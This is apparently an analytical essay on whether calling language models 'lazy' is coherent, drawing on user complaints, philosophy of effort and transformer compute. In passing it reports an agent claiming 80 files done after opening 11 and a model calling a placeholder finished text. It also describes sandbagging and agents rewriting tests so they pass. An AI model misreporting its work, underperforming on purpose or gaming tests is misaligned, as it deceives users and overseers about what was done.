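# Whether "laziness" is a coherent description of language model behavior

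## What people mean when they call a language model lazy

People call a language model "lazy" when it does less of a task than they asked for and they believe it could have done all of it. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Programmers make this complaint most often. They may ask for a complete function and get only the first few lines, with a placeholder comment for the rest, or leave a model to fix a program on its own and find that it stopped before running the tests.

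Reporters and researchers have collected many such cases. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that in November 2023 the startup founder Matthew Wensing asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for roughly 50 lines of code and got a few examples to use as a template. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reports that other users got a little code and an instruction to "fill in the rest". One contributor to *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, described replies that promised a written-out text, gave a placeholder instead, and then described the text as ready. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) found similar results in deliberate tests. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave five challenges in aligning AI with human values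 when asked for eight, and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay.

### The GPT-4 complaints of 2023 and 2024

The word "lazy" became common through complaints about GPT-4, which multiplied in November 2023. On 28 November, Rohit Krishnan posted a list of complaints on X that many news sites picked up. The model had replied that a file was too long to convert, and had written only the first three lines of a table. Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* reproduced a post in which Krishnan blamed safety training. Another user, Eric Hartford, asked for a streaming client in the programming language Kotlin. He got a list of steps and, when he insisted on code, an incomplete program. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot* reports that Hartford said ChatGPT would have written the code directly a few weeks earlier.

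People who call a model lazy are comparing its answer with what it could have written, while those who call it lazier are comparing it with its own past. Most complaints in 2023 mixed the two comparisons. The comparison with the past is much harder to check because few users had kept earlier answers to the same requests.

OpenAI replied on 8 December through the ChatGPT account on X. Search Engine Roundtable preserves the wording: the company had not updated the model since 11 November, the change "certainly isn't intentional", and model behavior "can be unpredictable". A second post the same day explained that the model had not somehow changed itself. Differences in behavior could be subtle, the company wrote, perhaps only some prompts had got worse, and customers and employees might need a long time to notice. (Some press reports, among them Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should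 now be much less lazy!’*, credit these posts to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.)

This denial rules out an update after 11 November, but the 11 November version may have given short answers from the start, with users taking two or three weeks to notice the pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* identifies that version as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI pointed toward this explanation in further posts, which The Decoder summarizes, saying that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and in how often they refuse. However, according to Matsakis, two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some of the trouble to a known software bug. A given bad answer could therefore have come from either chance variation in training or the bug.

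On 25 January 2024, OpenAI announced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), intended "to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn’t complete a task". The company said it completed tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly" than its predecessor. The announcement included benchmark scores for two other new models but no figure for laziness. OpenAI also did not explain what it had repaired, as The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* noted. On 4 February, Altman joked on X that GPT-4 had made a slow start on its New Year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy", a post quoted in full in Tom’s Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future*. OpenAI had therefore accepted the complaint as real, but outsiders do not know how often the behavior occurred before or after the update. A forum thread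 on how to deal with "lazy" GPT-4 gathered 195 replies and was still active in December 2024, according to the related topics listed beside donitel's post *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* (2023).

People now apply the word to systems newer than GPT-4, especially agents, which are models that carry out many steps with software tools while nobody watches. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that a user gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and, where possible, fix. The agent's final report listed all 80 as done, but the user found that it had opened only 11. Nolan got this anecdote second-hand, through the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Claude Code also drew many better-documented complaints in the spring of 2026. In November 2026, testers at the company Every found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "stopped too soon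 on end-to-end builds", as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### How the same model can give different answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to a prediction of the next token. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds, and they do not change as people use a deployed model. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences or reinforcement learning (training by reward), and it shapes how the model responds, including how long its answers tend to be.

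The system prompt is a set of instructions, often including the date, that the operator (the company offering the product) places before the user's message. Reasoning tokens are the tokens that many recent models write to work through a problem before answering. On these models, an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, controls how much work the model puts into a request. Anthropic's developer account wrote of one 2026 model, "Effort controls how much it thinks", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

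A language model's behavior can vary even when its weights stay fixed, and the first reason is sampling. A forward pass yields a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writing a list of eight items has a 5 percent chance of ending the list after each of the first seven. The chance that all eight appear is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70 percent. About three answers in ten would then fall short, so a user could get a full list on Monday and a short one on Tuesday from the same model. If the chance of ending were 10 percent, more than half of the answers would fall short. A small shift in each prediction can therefore add up to a difference that users notice.

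Such a shift can come from the prompt or from a setting. The operator may rewrite the system prompt without telling anyone, and even the date in it might matter. Nagpaul mentions that the developer Rob Lynch reported shorter answers when the prompt contained a December date than when it contained a May one. As for settings, Anthropic made medium effort the default in Claude Code, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, and a user who had never touched the setting would have got the new default.

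The mix of requests can also change. By January 2024, more than 70 percent of requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 API customers, who build the model into their own software, had moved to GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted much longer inputs. People who can paste in a whole program will ask for work on all of it, and a long job leaves more room for omissions than a short one. Nobody has shown whether this contributed to the complaints, but it could have done so even if the model handled any given request the same way as before.

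In its January announcement, OpenAI introduced the label "gpt-4-turbo-preview", which always points to the latest preview version, so a developer who uses it may get new weights under the same name. "The same model" can therefore mean the same weights, the same product or only the same label, and a complaint that a model has become lazier is hard to assess until the complainant says which.

### Four explanations

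Users, journalists and developers have proposed many causes for particular cases. They come down to four.

The first is a learned habit of brevity. Post-training rewarded short answers, and the model now gives them even when the user wants a long one. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, explained to Nolan how this can happen. Human graders favored long answers because they looked thorough, but long answers cost more to produce, so developers then trained for concision, sometimes too strongly.

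Another possibility is a product change, in which the company alters the model, its settings or its instructions to make the service faster or cheaper. *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* included suspicions of such a change in December 2023. The Decoder reported a related hypothesis, that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo (trained a smaller model to reproduce the answers of a larger one) to cut costs. OpenAI had a motive. Matsakis cites an outside estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run in early 2023, and OpenAI had just halted new subscriptions for lack of capacity. But she found no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and a motive alone doesn't show whether any savings were intended or accidental.

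The third possible explanation is that the model learned from text by people who slow down at certain times, such as December, and imitates them when the prompt suggests such a time.

The last is a mistaken impression, in which the model does as much as before but the user's expectations or attention have changed. In an earlier dispute, in July 2023, users said that GPT-4 was losing ability. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Users' impressions also depend on what they can see of the model's work. An Anthropic employee acknowledged in 2026 that changes in presentation affect how users perceive performance, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

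These explanations can overlap. If a company retrains a model to write less because tokens cost money, the shorter answers reflect both a product change and a learned habit. A user may also correctly notice that an answer is incomplete but be mistaken in thinking that last month's answers were better.

### Two senses of the word

The complaints also differ. Some people report only that the model did less than it could, while others add that it did not care to do more. Both groups describe a shortfall, which is the difference between what a model delivers and what it can be shown to deliver on the same task under other instructions or settings. Laziness in the behavioral sense is a shortfall on a task within the model's ability, whatever the cause. Laziness in the full sense is a shortfall that occurs because the agent is disinclined to make the effort. We ordinarily use the full sense for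 people, so a pupil who hands in half the exercises because of a fever is not lazy.

Researchers mostly use the behavioral sense. Ma and Liu define laziness as "premature truncation of responses or partial compliance with multi-part requests". In their essay task, the model wrote 326 words at first, and 988 after they added a system instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible and made the sampling more random. Because they changed both at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction, but it does show that the model could write an essay of nearly the requested length. Their list task is weaker evidence of that ability. The list was slightly shorter with the extra instruction, at 269 words against 299, and they do not report how many items it contained.

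*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) goes further in separating the word from any motive. It uses "task laziness" for a habit that researchers deliberately used training examples to instill in a model. When given a list of 8 to 14 items, the model sometimes completes the first few and stops. The label describes this behavior and does not depend on any reluctance in the model.

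Users and commentators often mean laziness in the full sense. The forum contributor who complained about placeholders rejected the word "lazy" but still gave the model a motive, since the contributor thought it was "bored". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi wrote that an Anthropic model released in 2026 "could do the thing, it simply decided not to do the thing". Another run of the same task could confirm that the model was able to do it, but no number of completed runs would establish that it had decided not to.

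Even the behavioral sense excludes some cases that look like laziness. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents handle long cases on behalf of patients, counted 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them, or 71 percent, the agent declared itself finished while required work remained; only 219 runs reached the action limit. Almost all of the early finishes included some real work, and the researchers conclude that the agents mainly failed to find the route to a solution. The two models tested with a ready-made plan could usually carry it out. An agent that stops because it has not found the next step is not stopping for lack of effort, and its unfinished case counts as laziness in the behavioral sense only if the same agent can be shown to find that step under other instructions or settings.

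## What laziness requires, and whether a model can meet the conditions

Ability is only one of the things that laziness in the full sense requires. Burton (2014), in *How to Go From Lazy to Idle*, writes as a psychiatrist that people are lazy when they can do something they ought to do but are reluctant because of the effort. *The many faces of laziness* (2024), a philosophical article, adds that a lazy person has no standard excuse, such as depression. Put together, these give five conditions:

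1. The agent has a reason to do the task.
2. It is able to do the task.
3. It falls short, whether by doing the task badly, doing part of it or not starting.
4. It has no excuse, such as an order to do less, an obstacle, or ignorance of what the task involves.
5. It falls short because it is disinclined to make the effort.

An ill worker has an excuse and perhaps lacks the ability to do the work. A worker whose manager has asked for the bare minimum also has an excuse, and arguably doesn't fall short, because the minimum was the task. An expert who finishes in ten minutes what takes a beginner an hour has left nothing undone, though she may look lazy to anyone who measures effort by time spent.

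A document scanner that pulls two sheets through together and skips a page is a more awkward case. It can scan every page, as a second pass will usually confirm, so it meets the behavioral sense of laziness about as well as a chatbot does. Yet nobody thinks the scanner was reluctant, and a technician would look for a worn roller. Anyone who calls a language model lazy in a sense that doesn't also apply to the scanner therefore has to defend the fifth condition.

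Suppose a programmer asks a model for a complete file and gets 40 lines followed by the comment "rest of code here". The request gives the model a reason to comply, at least in the thin sense that the developer trained it to carry out requests. If the same model writes the rest when asked again, it was able to write the whole file and fell short the first time. Checking whether it had an excuse takes more work. The system prompt may require brevity, the product may cap the length of a reply, or the request may have left it unclear whether the programmer wanted the whole file or only the changed lines. Even after ruling all of these out, the programmer still can't tell whether the model was disinclined to write the rest, because a placeholder looks the same whatever caused it.

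The five conditions do not cover every use of the word. *The many faces of laziness* describes four kinds of laziness and denies that they share a core, comparing them to the overlapping similarities Wittgenstein found among games. One kind is a disproportionate preference for other activities over work. This has no obvious counterpart in a model, since a model that ends its answer early does not turn to another activity. Another kind, "conative" laziness, is a strong motivation against exertion, which a person may overcome every time. A jogger who finds each run a struggle but always goes is lazy in this sense without ever falling short.

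A third kind is self-deception, in which people persuade themselves that a task is not worth doing because they want to avoid the effort. Krishnan's complaint that GPT-4 had called a file too long to convert could be read this way. If a colleague said that about a file she could easily convert, we would suspect that she believed it because she wanted to avoid the work. For a model, a simpler possible explanation is that the sentence was likely to follow such a request.

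In the remaining and most familiar kind of laziness, a person often believes that acting now would be best overall, knows that it will take effort, and fails to act for lack of motivation. *The many faces of laziness* adds that a person who has no thoughts about what is best or desirable may be thoughtless rather than lazy. This alternative deserves more attention in discussions of models. A model that produces a placeholder without registering at all that the full file would be better is closer to thoughtless. If the model wrote in its reasoning tokens that the whole job was needed and then proposed to skip most of it, that could be evidence against thoughtlessness. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a model trained on human writing can write such a sentence without the state that would produce it in a person.

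### What counts as effort

The fifth condition depends on what effort is, and researchers disagree about that. *The "Effort Elephant" in the Room* describes the definitions in use as often imprecise and sometimes "diametrically opposed". In *Seven Sins*, an interview with Down To Earth, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht says that laziness itself is not necessarily a scientific term.

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) defines effort as the subjective intensification of mental or physical activity in the service of a goal. It also describes effort as the process that mediates between how well an organism could perform and how well it does. For example, someone who knows algebra may still get simple problems wrong for lack of effort. *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017) describes the same role in terms of information processing, with effort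 mediating between the task's demands and the capacity available for it, and how faithfully the person carries out the processing.

If effort were simply whatever stands between what a model could deliver and what it does deliver, models would make efforts all the time. But that would mean little, because many other things, such as a cap on reply length, could fill the same role. Inzlicht and colleagues exclude such cases by adding that effort is volitional, something organisms apply rather than something that happens to them. They also distinguish effort from difficulty, which is a property of the task. Holding seven items in memory is harder than holding three, however hard anyone tries.

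*Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* makes a related distinction between the resources a task recruits automatically and the engagement a person controls. A model that writes more reasoning tokens for a harder problem resembles the automatic case, even if each token takes nearly the same computation. Laziness concerns the engagement an agent controls, so a token count cannot establish that a model is lazy.

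Psychologists have long held that an organism choosing between similarly rewarding options learns to avoid the one that takes more work, which they call the law of least work. Rats learn to avoid the more strenuous arm of a maze, and people often accept a smaller reward to escape effort. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that this account is incomplete because effort can also add value. Mountaineers value a climb because it is arduous, and people will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same piece built by an expert. Effort can also become attractive through experience. Rats that had earned rewards by pressing a lever hard later persisted longer in an unrelated runway task than rats that had only needed to press lightly. Students rewarded for demanding mental work also tried harder afterwards on unrelated tasks.

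This shows that an agent can make an effort without disliking it, and that past rewards can change how willing it is to make one. A developer who trains a model by reward might in principle make it more or less willing.

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban and Myers, 2013) offers an explanation of why mental work feels unpleasant. Some mental mechanisms can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them on one task means giving up the next-best use. The paper argues that the feeling of effort is the output of weighing these costs against the benefits, and that it motivates people to withdraw those mechanisms from the task. *Towards a Definition of Efforts* (Massin, 2017) illustrates the idea with a mathematical problem, whose opportunity cost is low when the alternative is letting the mind wander and higher when the alternative is dinner with friends.

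A long reply occupies chips that the operator could use to serve other customers, but the model has no other activity to give up by continuing. A developer can pass some of the operator's scarcity on to the model in training, for instance through a length penalty, which deducts reward for each token. The resulting model may stop early because extra tokens reduced its reward in training, without weighing any alternative at the time.

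The cost-benefit view also makes it harder to say when anyone is lazy. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* maintains that the evidence does not show people to be inherently lazy, and that they keep up an effort as long as the outcome justifies it. But then a person who stops because the rest is not worth the effort may have judged correctly. Burton answers that a lazy person's motive to spare effort outweighs the motive to do the "right or best or expected thing", and he grants that somebody must first have worked out what that is. For a coding model, the user and the company paying for the chips may well disagree about it.

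Massin prefers to define effort in terms of force. In the physical case, an agent makes an effort when it exerts a force on a body to move it or hold it still, and an opposing force at least partly counteracts it. The intensity of the effort equals the part of the force that meets resistance. Massin borrows an example from Descartes in which every object recedes as fast as a hand approaches it, so people could exert force but would make no effort. The rival definition measures effort by how much of a limited resource the agent spends. Massin thinks the two definitions apply to the same cases, but that the one based on force is more fundamental.

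In one of his arguments for this, he imagines a being with infinite energy that finds lifting weights hard and unpleasant, and grimaces as it does so, but never gets tired. The idea of effort allows for such a being, though it may be impossible in practice. If he is right, the fact that a model never tires does not show that it cannot make an effort.

On this account, a model lacks an obvious source of resistance. When a child lifts a heavy weight, Massin finds two efforts, one against gravity and another against the unpleasantness of continuing. A lazy child gives in to the unpleasantness. It is hard to say what would correspond to that unpleasantness in a language model, and Massin allows that even in people, talk of mental forces may be only a useful device. It is easier to treat tokens as a resource and count how many a model used, but the count doesn't explain why it used no more.

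Most of these accounts involve feelings, so it helps to distinguish effort from the feeling of effort, as Bermúdez and Massin urge in *Efforts and their Feelings*. The feeling of effort also differs from discomfort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while doing a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated at only 0.46, and over the course of the task effort ratings tended to fall while discomfort rose. Discomfort predicted whether people would be willing to repeat the task, but rated effort did not. If laziness is a matter of willingness, it may have more to do with discomfort than with effort itself.

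### The argument that the word is incoherent

People who object to calling models lazy usually have something like this in mind:

1. To be lazy is to fall short because of an aversion to effort.
2. An aversion requires that there be something it is like to make the effort (in other words, that it feel a certain way), or at least a motive to avoid it.
3. Language models have neither feelings nor motives.
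4. So no language model is lazy.

The conclusion follows from the premises and does not affect the behavioral sense of "lazy." But it does not establish that calling a model lazy is incoherent. Calling a hardworking person lazy is false, whereas calling the number seven lazy is incoherent because numbers cannot be lazy or diligent. The description would be incoherent for models in the same way only if they could not have motives, and the third premise is only that they have none. Establishing incoherence would require showing that a system built to predict tokens could never acquire anything that counts as a motive.

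Laziness also may not require an aversion to effort. In the most familiar kind that *The many faces of laziness* describes, the person "does not have, or fails to mobilise," the motivation to act, so a lack of drive is enough. Models could meet this condition more easily, but it may be too weak, since a scanner lacks drive too. Lacking drive counts as laziness only in an agent that considers the task worth doing, so the question remains whether a model registers that it is.

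A second reply is that laziness does require aversion, but aversion can be defined functionally, by its effects on behavior. On this definition, an agent is averse to effort if it has a state that leads it to avoid work across many kinds of task, competes with its other aims, and can be outweighed by a large enough reward. People show this pattern when they accept less money to avoid effort. Whether the state also feels like anything is a separate question. If training gave a model such a state, the model would be averse to effort in this sense, and its shortfalls could be laziness in the full sense.

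People who think laziness requires feeling will object that the functional reading describes something else, and their objection cannot be refuted on the functional reading alone. That reading is still coherent and testable. The test is demanding because the model must avoid the work itself, even when the answer is short. A tendency to stop after 300 words would not pass, because it would cut short an easy recital as readily as a difficult proof.

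The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters, if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. He called this the intentional stance. It involves working out what the thing should believe and want, then expecting it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a program to protect its queen, though she knows nothing about its code.

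By that standard, "lazy" has to predict something that plainer descriptions do not. We expect a lazy employee to cut corners when nobody checks and to work harder when a bonus depends on it. If a model's omissions followed the same pattern, the word would help predict them, but it would add nothing if "tends to write short answers" predicted them equally well. Critics find Dennett's stance too generous, since he was willing to apply it in a limited way even to a thermostat. This is a weakness here, because a reader who wants to know whether a model differs from a scanner learns only that they differ in degree.

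Other defenders of the word apply it to a character rather than to the model. Oblomov, in Goncharov's novel of that name, is lazy, but the book is not. Similarly, the network may be producing the words of an assistant character who is lazy. This makes the description coherent without any claim about feelings in the network, and it would suit a model that imitates people who slow down. But it fits many of the complaints badly, because an assistant that cheerfully announces a finished program and supplies half of it is not playing a reluctant character. The omission also leaves a real user with an incomplete program, while Oblomov's undone chores harm nobody outside the book. To explain the omission, one still has to ask why the network produced only half of the program.

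Calling a model lazy in the full sense is therefore coherent, unless a further argument shows that models could not have motives. But an unfinished answer is very weak evidence that a given model was lazy in this sense.

### Choosing the easier task

Better evidence would come from choices. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) reports six experiments in which people chose freely between courses of action that required different amounts of controlled thinking. The design separates reluctance from inability, because participants can do either task and their choices show which one they would rather avoid.

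An experimenter could give a language model the same kind of choice, but a model trained to be correct might choose easier tasks only because it makes fewer mistakes on them. The two options should therefore differ in the amount of work but not in the chance of success. For example, the model might choose between checking 10 short records and checking 200, after the experimenter has confirmed that it can do both reliably. Both options should also cover the same topic, since a model may prefer some topics to others.

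A model's choices may also differ from its later behavior. Assistants in training examples tend to sound eager, so a model might seem diligent by picking the 200 records, then fall short by checking only 30 of them. A model could also prefer the short job but still complete the long one whenever a user assigned it, like the reluctant jogger. To support a charge of laziness in the full sense, an experimenter would need to find both the preference and the shortfall in the same model, and show that the shortfall shrinks when the preference weakens.

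### Four things that look like laziness

A model that cannot do a task may still produce a confident, partial answer. Trying again with clearer instructions, more attempts or a higher effort setting can test for this. If the model then succeeds, it had the ability. Repeated failure is less conclusive, because nobody can try every instruction, but it makes laziness a poor first guess. Most of the agents that gave up early in *BABA-Bench* seem to have lacked the ability.

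In a refusal, the model declines a task, usually because it treats the request as harmful or against its rules. Krishnan blamed safety training for the behavior behind the GPT-4 complaints, which would make some of it refusal. Shrinking the task helps distinguish refusal from avoiding work. A model that refuses to write a dangerous 500-line program should also refuse to write a dangerous five-line one, but a model that is avoiding work should write the shorter one.

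**Deliberate underperformance**, which researchers often call sandbagging, means doing badly on purpose, for instance to seem less capable in a test. This may take extra work, since a convincing wrong answer can be harder to construct than a correct one. A lazy agent's poor result is a side effect of saving effort, and the agent would accept a better result if it took no extra effort.

**Exploiting a flawed test.** Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program and judges the repair by whether the tests pass. The agent rewrites the tests so that they pass. This may be a shortcut, but some such tricks take more ingenuity than repairing the program would. The agent has pursued the developer's measure of success instead of the result the developer wanted, and asking it to work harder could make it pursue that measure more thoroughly.

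### What the shorthand is worth

When a user calls a model "lazy", a developer can infer that the answer was incomplete and that the user believes the model could have finished it. If the user is right, asking again, giving fuller instructions or raising the effort setting may recover the missing work without waiting for a more capable model. A developer told only that the model "failed" would have no particular reason to try these remedies.

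Calling a model lazy also implies that reluctance is the cause, which the person using the word has rarely tested. They may try to encourage the model, offer it a tip or scold it. If the output improves, they may take this as confirmation, even though any change to a prompt can change the output. The actual cause could be a default setting that they have never looked at.

Calling a model lazy can also blame the model's character for a decision the company made. When a company instructs its model to be brief, or sets a lower default effort to save money, it is in the position of a manager who orders the bare minimum, and we direct our complaint about such an order to the manager.

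## Whether effort can vary when every token costs the same compute

There is also a technical objection to calling a model lazy, and it does not depend on whether models have motives. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers, and in the standard design every token passes through all of them. The objection goes like this:

1. A standard transformer runs the same layers, and so does the same amount of computation, for every token.
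2. It therefore cannot try harder on one token than on another.
3. So effort does not apply to it, and neither does laziness.

The premise that every token gets the same compute is close to the truth. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) points out that a common token in a predictable context gets the same compute as a rare token in an unfamiliar one. Most large language models still work this way, according to *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026).

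### What a token costs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that a forward pass takes roughly this many arithmetic operations per token:

2N + (2 × layers × context length × width)

N is the number of weights, excluding those that store the vocabulary. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N. The term in brackets is the compute used by attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. Context length is the number of tokens in the input, and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the layers.

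Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their sub-networks, called experts, as *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. For these models, N should count only the weights the token uses. If every token goes through the same number of experts, every token still uses the same amount of compute.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights. Leaving attention aside, each token takes 200 billion operations. An answer of 200 tokens takes 40 trillion operations, and 20,000 reasoning tokens take 4,000 trillion, or 100 times as many.

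Attention adds little compute per token until the context gets long. In the standard layout that Kaplan and colleagues assume, N equals 12 × layers × width², so the attention term divided by 2N is the context length divided by 12 times the width. For a model with 83 layers and a width of 10,000, which has about 100 billion weights, attention adds less than 1 percent to the compute per token at a context of 1,000 tokens, about 17 percent at 20,000, and 100 percent at 120,000. Researchers typically drop the term, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, but a coding agent's context in a long session may be far too long to ignore it.

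Strictly speaking, then, tokens do not all take the same compute. But the difference does not reflect effort, because it depends on a token's position and not on its difficulty. A closing bracket at the end of a long file uses more compute than the crucial step of a proof near the start of a conversation.

### From tokens to responses

The objection goes wrong between its second and third steps, where it moves from a premise about individual tokens to a conclusion about whole responses, which are what users complain about. A model that uses 200 billion operations on every token can use 40 trillion on a request or 100 times that, depending on when it stops.

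The extra tokens can also allow computation that a single forward pass can't do. Within one pass, the number of layers limits how many steps can build on each other, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, as a way around this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer can go back into the first.

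Experiments confirm that the amount of computation per response makes a large difference to performance. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests whether teams of models with unequal information can take the right actions on a bomb. It ran Qwen-3.8-Flash on the same 216 episodes with three reasoning budgets. The model succeeded in 20.4 percent of episodes with reasoning switched off, 30.6 percent with a cap of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and 59.7 percent with no cap. Moving from no reasoning to capped reasoning cut timeouts from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

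Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar drop on the abstract puzzles of *PotARCin* (2026), where it fully solved 37.6 percent of tasks with a thinking budget and 21.8 percent without one. Between models, however, the one that writes more does not always score higher. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), thinking mode multiplied the output of Gemma-4-31B by 3.7 and that of Qwen-3.6-27B by 5.5. In that mode, Qwen wrote 1.6 times as much as Gemma, but Gemma got the higher average score.

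The experimenter changed a setting in all these tests, but response length also varies a great deal when the settings stay the same. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prints two answers that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave to the same geometry problem at the same effort setting. One took 3,725 tokens and was correct. The other took 27,724 tokens, ended with "Given limited time, I will output placeholder", and guessed 207 when the answer was 293. A user who saw only the last lines would probably call the second answer lazy, though it used more than seven times as many tokens.

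Extra tokens help some models much more than others. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models fresh attempts at mathematics problems with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. On problems that each model could not solve almost at once, Ministral-3's success rate rose from 0 to 79 percent as the budget grew, while Gemma-4's stayed between 10 and 12 percent. If both models stopped on their own after 1,000 tokens, Ministral-3 would often fall short of what it could do, but Gemma-4 mostly would not, at least within that range of budgets.

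A defender of the objection can reply that writing more is not the same as trying harder. A clerk who works at a leisurely pace for ten hours makes no more effort at any given moment than one who does so for an hour, and psychologists often define effort as an intensification of activity. This is a fair point about the word "effort", but a defender who makes it accepts that a model can put more or less work into a request, and the most common complaint is about work left undone because the model stopped early. The defender is left with only the narrower claim that a model cannot vary the intensity of its work within a forward pass.

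### Designs in which tokens differ in cost

Some networks don't use the same amount of compute for every token. An early-exit network stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction seems good enough. In adaptive-depth networks, a learned component sets how many layers each input or token gets. A recurrent-depth or looped network runs the same block of layers several times, and can repeat it more often for some tokens than for others.

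The idea goes back at least to 2016, when Alex Graves proposed a network that adds up a probability of halting at each step and uses the total to decide when to stop. More recently, *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* presented a design that skipped 14 to 23 percent of the usual work, counted in layers per token, and lost less than half a percent in quality. However, the tests used small models that predict text one character at a time.

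Looped networks do not automatically vary their effort either. In the basic form that *LT2* (2026) describes, every token goes through the same number of loops. An optional mechanism lets a token stop once its representation has settled, but the researchers kept the number of loops fixed during pre-training. *AdaPonderLM* (2026), which trains a model to choose its depth for each token, describes mainstream recurrent models as using a fixed amount of computation.

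These designs were therefore still mainly research projects in 2026, though companies rarely publish the details of their leading models, and some of those models may use such a design. It is also unclear how well the designs match computation to need. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* argues that researchers rarely test them on tasks where the difficulty of each token is known. Without such tests, researchers can't easily tell whether the tokens that get extra layers need them.

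A model with adaptive depth could save compute on a token by halting at layer 20, even when continuing to layer 40 would have produced a better prediction. A standard transformer uses the same compute for a bad prediction as for a good one. If laziness is a way of saving effort, a standard transformer would save none by being lazy within a forward pass.

### What happens between the layers

Even if all the layers run, a model might make more use of them for some tokens than for others. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the network converts the final state into a prediction. Researchers can examine how much the model uses its layers by applying the same conversion to an earlier state, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have predicted at that point.

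Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a refined version of this method on four open models. In one of them, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the language made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80 percent of those early predictions. On average, predictions of function words such as "the" settled at earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question was several tokens long, like "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest.

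Some tokens need more layers than others, but a model does not necessarily use more layers when a problem is hard. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the computation for later tokens changed. From this they calculated a score that rises when the later layers matter more. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in questions that chain several facts together. They conclude that the models process everything with "a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget". However, the test used only 20 examples at each level. Small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so a transformer can apparently learn to vary how many layers it uses, even if the large models they examined had not.

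### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues nevertheless propose a measure of effort based on depth. They call it the deep-thinking ratio, and they calculate it as follows:

1. For each token in an answer, convert the hidden state at every layer into a prediction, using the model's own final conversion step.
2. Measure the distance between each of these predictions and the final one. The measure they use, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two predictions are identical and rises to a fixed maximum as they move apart.
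3. Find the first layer at which the distance is 0.5 or less. This is where the token "settles".
4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so the token must settle at layer 31 or later.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of tokens in the answer.

If 30 of the 200 tokens in an answer settle at layer 31 or later, the ratio is 0.15. Step 3 uses only the first layer at which a prediction comes close to the final one, so a prediction that comes close at layer 12, moves away and returns at layer 33 counts as settling at layer 12, even though the model revised it late.

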